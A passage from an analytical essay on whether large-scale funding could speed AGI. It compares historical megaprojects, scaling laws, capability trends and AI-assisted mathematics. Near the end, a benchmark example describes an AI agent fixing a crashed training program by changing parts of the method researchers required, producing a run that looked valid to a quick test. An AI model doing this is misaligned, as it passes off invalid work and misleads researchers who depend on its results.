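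The British government set up a committee to investigate whether a uranium bomb could be built. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had started with more scepticism than belief but was now convinced. It expected a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost about £5 million, and expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass does not explode. It relied on its judgement that the estimated critical size was unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter.

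According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British findings helped turn the American effort around, because the scientists behind them had great credibility with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research. But the British committee backed only gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas seeps through very fine barriers and the lighter isotope gets through slightly faster. It dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge.

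Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's uranium research, seems to have made an estimate similar to the MAUD Committee's figure of about two years. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg told him in 1942 that scientists had solved the problem in theory, but that production would take at least two years even with maximum support. The British and Americans treated such estimates as a reason to hurry, while the German leadership, which wanted weapons sooner, never funded a full-scale project.

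Heisenberg's wartime understanding of critical mass is less clear. In August 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded him telling other captured scientists that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He reasoned that splitting a kilogram takes about 80 doublings, and that the sphere must be large enough to hold a neutron while it wanders through 80 collisions. This is a mistake, because a bomb can work even if many neutrons escape, as long as each generation is larger than the one before. Within about a week he produced a much better calculation. A German army report of February 1942 had already suggested 10 to 100 kilograms, so historians still dispute how much he knew during the war.

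The German physicists also made a serious experimental mistake. Their planned reactor needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. After measuring impure graphite in 1941, they concluded that graphite would not work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi and Szilard obtained purer graphite, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago used a pile of graphite and natural uranium to run the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

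The Americans committed to building production reactors before Fermi's experiment showed that a reactor was possible. The day before the experiment, General Leslie Groves authorised the chemical company DuPont to design and build them, according to a history from Y-12, one of the project's plants at Oak Ridge.

### Problems that remained after the sprint began

Two weeks after the Chicago experiment, the committee in charge of the project set out its position in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). Since June it had raised its estimate of the critical mass from between 5 and 10 kilograms to about 15, and it now thought that an efficient bomb would need 25. Physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. They were less sure of plutonium, a new element that reactors produce from uranium-238. To settle the matter they needed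 about half a kilogram of it, and producing that much would itself take a large investment.

The committee estimated the total cost at around $400 million but warned of "completely unknown factors". The government eventually spent more than $2 billion, according to the Department of Energy. The committee's schedule was much more accurate. It saw an extremely small chance that regular bomb production would begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The first test took place in July 1945.

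The planners coped with their ignorance by funding several methods at once. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Gosling's official history for the Energy Department, a review committee in May 1942 could not identify the best way to produce the explosive, so it recommended pursuing gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and the reactor, all as fast as possible. By November the project had dropped only the centrifuge. It then took the other methods straight to full scale without building pilot plants, according to the same history. At this stage the electromagnetic method would have needed at least 22,000 cells to produce a kilogram a day, and reviewers wanted a fivefold improvement before they would consider it practical.

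The reviewers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance, as the MAUD Committee had. But by 1945 the project was passing uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants in turn. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the government's official postwar account, explains that a combination may work best because different processes suit different stages of enrichment. If the Americans had funded only gaseous diffusion, they would probably not have had enough enriched uranium for a bomb in August 1945.

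The most serious surprise came in 1944. Los Alamos had planned to set off both its uranium and plutonium bombs with a gun that fired one piece of the material into another. According to the Department of Energy's *Early Bomb Design*, scientists in 1943 understood uranium's properties reasonably well but had worked with only tiny samples of plutonium. When plutonium stays in a reactor, some of it absorbs extra neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, which releases neutrons spontaneously. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction while the two pieces are still approaching each other, which melts them before they meet. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, and measurements on reactor-bred plutonium confirmed it.

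On 17 July 1944 the project abandoned the plutonium gun. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The Department of Energy says this looked like a long shot at the time. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing implosion as a low priority and had struggled to compress the plutonium evenly. John von Neumann had argued in late 1943 that much faster compression would help. After the gun was abandoned, Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion. The device worked at its first test on 16 July 1945.

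Nobody had identified the need for explosive lenses by 1942, although Levin and Maas suggest otherwise by listing them among the sub-problems that were unidentified in 1932. Neddermeyer proposed his implosion work in 1943, and the idea of using lenses to shape the blast came in 1944. The project's initial plan therefore omitted one of its hardest engineering problems. The project recovered because it had a year, a large laboratory and a uranium gun that would work even if implosion failed.

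### Apollo and the Low Committee

NASA's engineers were considering a Moon landing two years before President Kennedy proposed one. NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) shows that in May 1959 a planning committee put a landing seventh in a sequence of nine steps, but could not agree on whether to make it the long-range goal. John Logsdon's chapter *Planning for a Lunar Journey* describes a 1958 Air Force proposal to land a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. Logsdon found that such military plans generally underestimated the time and money required.

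In February 1961, a working group led by George Low, NASA's chief of manned space flight, produced the agency's first fully developed plan. The group wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" to make safe manned flight to the Moon feasible overall. But in the previous sentence, it warned against assuming that it could clearly foresee all the major problems.

It considered weightlessness and radiation the most serious unknowns. People had experienced at most one minute of weightlessness in flight. If astronauts could not tolerate it for days, the spacecraft would need artificial gravity, which would change its whole design. Nobody knew how much radiation shielding the astronauts would need, or what kind of surface the landing gear would meet. A spacecraft returning from the Moon would also hit the atmosphere with twice the kinetic energy of one returning from Earth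 orbit, and the surrounding hot gas would heat it in a way that had not mattered at lower speeds.

For each of these unknowns, Low's group identified research or planned flights that should provide an answer before engineers had to settle the design. For example, satellites and unmanned probes would measure the radiation and examine the lunar surface, and longer flights by animals and then people would test the effects of weightlessness. The group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971 at an average cost of $700 million a year for ten years, and specifically said that this was not a crash programme.

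On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Hansen (1995), in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, writes that NASA was not exactly sure how it could accomplish the mission at all, let alone so soon. Robert Gilruth, who led the group responsible for manned spacecraft, was aghast. The United States had sent only one man into space, on a fifteen-minute suborbital flight three weeks earlier.

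Low's confidence and Gilruth's alarm are compatible. Engineers could use Newton's mechanics to calculate how much energy they needed to send a given weight to the Moon, and rockets already under development could supply it in more than one way. Low's group considered using six or seven launches to assemble and fuel a vehicle in Earth orbit, or making the trip directly with a giant rocket, Nova. NASA could be confident that the trip was possible without knowing which method would work in time.

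In the end it used neither. William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, had calculated in 1960 that leaving the equipment for the return journey in orbit around the Moon could save half or more of the mission's weight. A small lander would go down to the surface and then rejoin the main craft. John Houbolt, a member of Low's group, campaigned for this method, and NASA adopted it in 1962 after a long dispute. Many engineers had resisted it because the two craft would have to meet in lunar orbit, where a failure would leave the crew stranded, and nobody had yet managed such a meeting even around the Earth.

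The plan therefore did not include the design that flew, just as the plan for the bomb did not include implosion. Low's group also greatly underestimated the cost, expecting $7 billion when Apollo cost at least $20 billion in the money of the time.

### Programmes that fell short

Levin and Maas say that DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative with a very primitive understanding of what the goal would involve. Even so, in 1983 DARPA proposed to spend $600 million over the first five years and set out a timetable. Faster chips and parallel computers would lead to machine vision, speech and expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human experts). Those would then lead to three military products: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

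In a 1985 demonstration, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. It was supposed to eventually cross open country at speed, but DARPA abandoned it a few years later and moved the programme's emphasis to high-performance computing. By 1993 the programme had spent about $1 billion. It advanced parallel computers and speech recognition, and contributed to a logistics planning program that the US military used in the Gulf War, but it did not produce the broad machine intelligence promised in the plan.

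Japan's Fifth Generation project bet on a narrower technical approach. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982, planned it for ten years and spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. The project aimed to build a computer that could reason, converse and translate. Its designers expected to do this with logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. They wanted hardware that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second.

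The engineers built large parallel machines that came close to the lower end of that range, but the machines could not hold a conversation or translate as the planners had hoped. Ordinary commercial computers also improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away. The researchers had largely solved the problem on their roadmap, which was fast deduction, but slow deduction was not what had kept computers from understanding.

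Both programmes were tiny compared with a sprint. An American project at 0.4% of GDP would have cost more than $14 billion a year in 1983, and Strategic Computing spent less than a hundredth of that. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about what a sprint would have done. Even so, a larger budget probably would not have rescued them, because no amount of money in 1983 could have bought the computing power that later made neural networks effective.

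The US Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 failed in a different way. Congress set the goals of operating a fusion engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, and supporters expected the programme to cost about $20 billion over 20 years. Their optimism had some basis in physics. In experiments, the time a magnetic chamber held its heat had risen regularly with the chamber's size and the density of the gas inside. But physicists had found this pattern mostly in gas heated by its own electric current. When they added powerful external heating in the early 1980s, the gas lost heat faster than the pattern predicted. In 1982 a German team recovered some of the loss by finding an operating mode that roughly doubled the time the gas held its heat.

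Congress never supplied the money. In 1986 the Energy Department mothballed a new $372 million fusion machine at Livermore, in California, before it had run any experiments. The crash programme never took place, so nobody can tell from this episode whether one begun in 1980 would have failed.

### Two vaccines

Vaccines allow a closer comparison, because researchers pursued the same kind of product with very different results. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now known as HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, which people often misremember as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial in volunteers began in 1987, close to her estimate. But there is still no licensed HIV vaccine, although worldwide spending on the search exceeded $800 million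 a year in the late 2010s.

The standard method for developing vaccines did not suit HIV because it relied on people recovering from a disease and becoming immune. People who recover from smallpox or measles are usually immune afterwards, which shows that the immune system can defeat the virus if something prepares it. Almost nobody clears an HIV infection. The virus inserts itself into the patient's DNA and mutates very quickly, and sugars cover most of its surface. Researchers therefore did not know what response a vaccine should produce. In 2009 a trial in Thailand reported 31% fewer infections among vaccinated people, but researchers stopped a follow-up trial in South Africa in early 2020 because a modified version of the vaccine had no effect.

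That same winter, scientists began work on a COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, after a large trial found it about 95% effective.

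Researchers could work this fast because they had solved much of the problem earlier. They knew from related coronaviruses that the vaccine should present the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. By 2017 they had found that two small changes held the spike of the MERS virus in the right shape. Others had discovered in 2005 how to modify RNA so the body tolerated it better, and drug makers had developed fatty particles that could carry it into cells. Most patients also recovered, so an effective immune response was possible.

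Nobody had licensed an RNA vaccine, however, and this one might still have failed. The German company CureVac, which used unmodified RNA in its vaccine, reported only 48% effectiveness in 2021. The US government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent about $18 billion, supported several candidates based on different technologies, and paid for factories before the trials finished.

### Reading the signals at the start

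Levin and Maas's first five signals concern the state of the research. The table gives a reading of each programme at its start, without hindsight as far as possible.

| Programme | Roadmapped sub-problems | Production function | Capital intensiveness | Parallelism | Feedback speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, December 1942 | Mostly | Rough | High | High | Fast for parts, none for the whole bomb | Success in 31 months |
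| Apollo, May 1961 | Yes | Good for rockets | High | High | Moderate | Success in 8 years |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Yes | For computer speed only | Moderate | Moderate | Fast for software | Missed main goals |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Yes | For inference speed only | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Missed main goals |
| Fusion Act, 1980 | Yes | Fitted to a narrow range | High | Moderate | Slow | Never funded |
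| HIV vaccine, 1984 | In outline | None | Low | Low | Slow | No licensed vaccine |
| COVID-19 vaccine, January 2020 | Yes | Partial, from related viruses | High | High | Fast | Success in 11 months |

Neither a detailed roadmap nor fast feedback distinguishes the successes from the failures. Strategic Computing had a more detailed timetable than the Manhattan Project, and the plans for the bomb and Apollo both lacked something that turned out to be essential. Programmers could test an expert system in an afternoon, but nobody could test an atomic bomb until they had made enough material for one.

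Parallelism tracks success better. The successful programmes had several plausible ways past their main obstacles and funded more than one. The Fifth Generation project depended on logic programming, and HIV researchers tried many vaccine candidates but had no known way to produce the immune response they needed. Capital intensiveness also tracks success, but it is hard to judge independently of the outcome, because people tend to conclude that money could buy progress after they have seen it do so. Fusion was just as capital-intensive in 1980, but its outcome isn't evidence for or against this signal.

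The production function matters most when it links inputs to the final goal. In 1942 physicists could estimate how much uranium a plant would yield and how much a bomb would need, though both estimates were poor. In 1961 engineers could calculate what a rocket had to lift. DARPA and the Japanese ministry could predict how fast their computers would run, but they had no way to estimate how much understanding that speed would produce. A planner can easily list sub-problems without knowing whether solving them all would achieve the goal.

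There are too few cases to put much weight on any of this. Without fusion, there are three successes and three failures. If a signal were assigned to three of the six at random, it would match the three successes one time in twenty. With five independent signals, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The readings also rely on hindsight. In 1983 an enthusiast for expert systems would have rated Strategic Computing's production function much higher, since adding more rules had already made such programs more useful.

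### A sample of famous successes

Levin and Maas infer that AGI will probably need large-scale engineering, but all five of their precedents are megaprojects that succeeded. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb one of the most famous and well-studied examples of a transformative technology. That fame makes it easy to learn from but a poor guide to what usually happens.

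Suppose people attempt 100 difficult technical goals. Small teams reach 50 of them cheaply, megaprojects reach 10, and nobody reaches the other 40. Someone who takes five precedents from the successful megaprojects will find that all five needed large-scale engineering. They would find the same if small teams had reached 5 of the goals, or 85. The five precedents are therefore no evidence of how likely the next difficult goal is to need a megaproject.

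The sample leaves out failed programmes, such as Samuel Langley's attempt at powered flight. The US War Department gave Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a man. The aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk after spending about $1,000 of their own money. They had concentrated on controlling an aircraft in flight, which Langley had largely neglected, and more funding would not have corrected his mistake.

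Expensive failures are missing from the sample as well. The United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft. Kennedy cancelled the work in March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing, because a useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. Including such projects would make the sample less encouraging about what governments get when they fund a goal they believe is close. Levin and Maas partly anticipate this when they say that runway sprints would be worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten were premature. That is reasonable given the stakes, but it does not make large-scale engineering any more likely to be necessary.

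A fairer test would start with a list that somebody wrote before knowing the results. In 1967, for example, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A historian could count how many needed a megaproject, how many came cheaply and how many never came. Levin and Maas did not attempt such a count.

Even a good count of past cases would not settle whether AGI will require a long engineering project after the key breakthrough, because cheap discoveries and large projects often follow one another. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission with equipment that fitted on a table, and their discovery made an enormous engineering project possible. It did not lead to a bomb at once because nobody had any separated uranium-235 or a plant that could make it. A keystone breakthrough in AI would lead to AGI at once only if the right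 computers and data already existed, and the historical cases cannot show whether they would.

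## When does more money shorten the work, and does it in AI?

More money shortens a project only where people can work on several parts of it at once. Levin and Maas express this with the metaphor of surface area, and a simple formula can put numbers on the idea:

T = S + P / R^λ

T is the time to completion in years. S is the work that must happen in sequence because each step depends on the result of the one before, and P is the work that people can divide among themselves. Both are measured in years at the present level of resources, and R is the multiple of those resources that a sponsor provides. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 to allow for duplicated effort, so ten times the resources do not finish the shared work ten times faster. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for AGI.

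The formula combines two older ideas. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest limits the gain. If λ were 1, the formula would be Amdahl's law. The exponent comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, in which doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery because some of them find the same things.

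Suppose two projects would each take ten years at present spending. The first has four years of sequential work and a λ of 0.5, so with ten times the resources it would take 4 + 6/10^0.5, or 5.9 years. The second has one year of sequential work and a λ of 0.8, so it would take 1 + 9/10^0.8, or 2.4 years.

| Project | Present resources | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 4, P = 6, λ = 0.5 | 10 years | 5.9 years | 4.6 years |
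| S = 1, P = 9, λ = 0.8 | 10 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |

To finish in five years, the project with four sequential years would need 36 times the resources, and the other would need less than three times. The project with four sequential years could not finish in under four years on any budget, but it would still count as a sprint under Levin and Maas's loose limit of eight years.

The formula applies only if the work is possible and somebody knows what it consists of. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, nobody can give S a value. A discovery can also turn sequential work into work that people can divide among themselves, as Prandtl's did for drag calculations.

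### Several attempts at once

A sponsor can also use money to try several methods when nobody knows which will work. Richard Nelson made the economic case for this in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). Early in a project, estimates of each design's cost and performance are usually poor, and development is cheap compared with the final stages. Nelson argued that a sponsor should therefore start several designs, learn from the early results and drop the weaker ones before the expensive work begins. The Manhattan Project did something like this with its enrichment methods.

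If four independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. With ten attempts, that chance rises to 97%.

Now suppose all the attempts rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each attempt still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of four succeeds falls to 49%. Adding more attempts hardly helps, because that chance can never exceed 50%.

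This matters in AI because the leading laboratories work in similar ways. They train transformers on enormous amounts of text and code, then improve them with reinforcement learning. If that combination lacks something essential, several companies could fail for the same reason. They also duplicate each other's successes. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). A second proof is a useful check, but it isn't a second discovery.

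Agent swarms, large numbers of AI agents working together on one task, raise the same issue. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes swarms as another way to turn computing power into results, but warns that they may be prone to groupthink. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they are much less independent than ten thousand people.

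In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reviews how well agents work in parallel. He accepts that swarms can solve many problems faster. But in the experiments he considers most informative, adding agents helped much less with harder problems, and each tenfold increase in their number often brought the same gain as the one before, or a smaller one. He admits that he has less data than he would like.

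He also cites figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If tokens were the only input that mattered, λ would be about 0.1, and doubling the output would take about a thousand times the input. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because experiments also need chips, and a researcher might use the extra tokens to design better experiments without running more. Still, the figures show that it would be misleading to treat each extra agent as an extra scientist.

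### What scaling laws predict

A sponsor would also want to know what a given amount of computing will achieve. The best-known answer for language models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

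L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, but the 1.69 remains, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. Chinchilla, the model this scaling law is popularly named after, had an N of 70 billion and a D of 1.4 trillion, so its predicted loss is about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

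The formula helps developers divide a budget between a larger model and more data, but its estimate of the limit is less reliable. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data for *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* and found that the original fit was poor. Their revised fit put the limit at about 1.82. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 after a hundredfold increase, which is impossible under the revised one, although both describe mostly the same experiments.

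Most of the recent gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning, which Chinchilla's formula does not cover. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, reports a study of it that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. By fitting the curve to the early part of a run, the researchers correctly predicted the model's performance at 100,000 hours. Some training methods that did well in short runs had lower ceilings, so the best method in a small test was not always the best for a large project.

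A developer who has seen only the beginning of such a curve may not be able to tell how high it will go. Imagine two training methods whose success rates after C units of computing are 60% × C/(C + 50) and 90% × C/(C + 80). After 5 units, the methods reach 5.5% and 5.3%. After 10 units, they both reach 10%. But after 1,000 units, the first reaches 57% and the second 83%. Khatri and colleagues could make a good prediction because they had already observed much more of the curve. Outsiders usually cannot repeat such work on the largest models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers have not published most of their scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

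Predicting performance on a particular task is harder than predicting the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably, as the method requires, on only 39% of them. On others it improved suddenly, got worse with scale or followed no clear pattern, and small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern. Task performance is harder to predict partly because a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. A model can get better at predicting text in general and still give a wrong answer more probability than the right one.

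AI developers now have a production function for loss and, with more effort, for some kinds of reinforcement learning, but they have nothing comparable for the whole range of cognitive tasks.

### Trends without an endpoint

Two measures track capability more directly. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with 50% success. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

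In the January data, the time horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Starting from 16 hours, a model would need about 3.4 more doublings to reach a month of full-time work, which would take ten months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. Success half the time is also a low standard for a long project. A project of ten such tasks would succeed about one time in a thousand if nobody corrected failures.

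The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it has recently been rising by about 14 points a year. A combined score is less likely than a single test to stop being useful when models reach full marks. But the index only measures how models compare on existing tests, and no particular score corresponds to AGI.

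A smooth trend does not show how much work remains, mainly because we don't know what point on it would amount to AGI. Someone could choose a time horizon of a month, a year or a career as the threshold, but a system that can finish a year-long programming project might still be unable to run a hospital ward.

The trends also depend on fast-growing inputs. According to studies collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training computation has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and staff numbers at the leading laboratories recently grew two to three times a year. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. If investors were no longer willing to raise their spending, the trends could slow without any change in the underlying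 science. A government considering a sprint would have to ask what its money would add to the growth that companies are already paying for.

### Capital or insight?

AI progress depends on both better algorithms and more computation. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed for a given level of capability. They report an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that it triples each year, and other estimates, covering more of the development process, of annual growth by factors of 3.5 and 10. Such figures make progress look like a steady flow of improvements that a sponsor might increase by hiring more people.

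In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed important innovations from small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several scales, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Allowing for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

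So a very large part of a decade's algorithmic progress came from a single idea. Eight researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight processors, which a university department could afford. The idea became so valuable only because companies later spent far more on computing, so money did more here than replace insight. Spending the same amount on LSTMs would have produced much less.

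Research itself has nevertheless become capital-intensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development computation for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. If researchers need those experiments to make progress, hiring more people without buying more chips will not help much.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers and computation could replace each other, using figures on wages, computing prices and staff numbers from leading laboratories. They mainly estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is high when a laboratory can easily use researchers in place of computation and near zero when it needs both in fixed proportions. One version of their model gave an elasticity well above 1, while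 another, which allowed for frontier experiments growing larger, gave roughly zero. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

If computation can replace researchers, λ could be fairly high in a sprint, because governments know how to buy chips and power plants. If a laboratory needs computation and researchers in fixed proportions, a sponsor must increase both, and there may not be many more people with the necessary skill. Large numbers of AI systems capable of doing the research would remove that limit, although the experiments would still need computation.

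### Fast answers and slow ones

Faster feedback shortens S, because researchers can begin the next step sooner. It also makes parallel work more useful, since a sponsor can quickly drop failed attempts. A programmer can test code in seconds, whereas a doctor may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment works.

When results can be checked quickly, AI developers soon learn whether a model has improved, and they can also use the check for training. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can produce many mathematics problems and train only on the answers that pass a check. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played against itself, mastered chess in four hours because it could play a huge number of games and score each one. A robot that has to handle real objects, or a manager whose decisions take a year to judge, can't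 practise nearly as fast.

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when its work can be checked reliably. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, too long for any person to check by hand, but it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel can check every logical step.

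Such a proof could mislead people if the checker wrongly accepted a faulty step, or if the code correctly proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that independently written checkers are unlikely to contain the same bug.

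The statement was also easy to trust because people had written it before there was any proof to fit. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described their formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July of the previous year. Other mathematicians later rewrote the new proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version passed independent checks too, so there is little reason left to doubt the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as open in late November, but its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

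The other results of that autumn are less certain. When Anthropic released its proof of the conjecture about algebraic computations, it said that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims. A proposed quantum theory of gravity, which a physicist at OpenAI developed with GPT-6 Astra, had no formal proof and was still disputed at the end of November. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the rest could contain errors. Its Navier–Stokes result, announced in September after a run by about 10,000 agents, was one of the main examples people gave of the power of swarms, but VentureBeat still called it a claim in late November.

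The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can now contribute original insight. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is weaker evidence that money can reliably buy such insight. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computation they used or how many other famous problems people at the company tried without success. Without a count of the failures, nobody can calculate what another million dollars would have achieved.

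### How checkable is AI research?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same thing to happen there. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI became better than the best people within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times and check its answers. AI research also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. He estimates that an automated researcher, working about ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week.

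If he is right, AIs doing research would shorten the sequential work, which hiring more people cannot do. The earlier example had four years of sequential work. If three of those years are spent thinking and programming and one is spent waiting for training runs to finish, an AI that thinks ten times as fast reduces the three years to 0.3. The year of waiting remains, so S falls from 4 to 1.3. With ten times the resources for the shared work, the whole project would take 3.2 years instead of 5.9, and waiting would account for almost a third of that time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a similar reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. Capability could grow towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to get from one generation of AI to the next rapidly approached zero.

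AI research may also be harder to check than Patel suggests. A researcher can quickly measure whether a change improves a small model, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage depended on scale. Khatri and colleagues found that the best training method in a short run could fall behind in a longer one. An automated researcher that relied on small, quick tests would tend to miss the kind of idea that produced most of the earlier progress, and more reliable tests are large, slow and expensive.

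AI research agents have shown a related weakness. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the agents' judgement about what counts as a good answer lags behind their ability to carry out the work.

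*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) tested seven models on 75 tasks from real research projects. Each agent received a researcher's request, a summary of earlier decisions and a folder of unfinished files and failed attempts. The best model met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks, and designing and running experiments were among the hardest stages for all seven. Three models met every general requirement on about 69% of the tasks, but their scores fell to between 28% and 40% when success also required respecting earlier decisions and the material in the folder.

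One task was to repair a training program that had crashed. Two attempts got it running again, and in both the model appeared to be learning normally. But one attempt had changed parts of the method that the researchers needed to keep, so only the other would have produced a valid experiment. A quick test would have passed both. The best models pass this demanding benchmark most of the time, so it is better evidence about where people are needed now than about how long they will be needed.

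### Can money buy insight?

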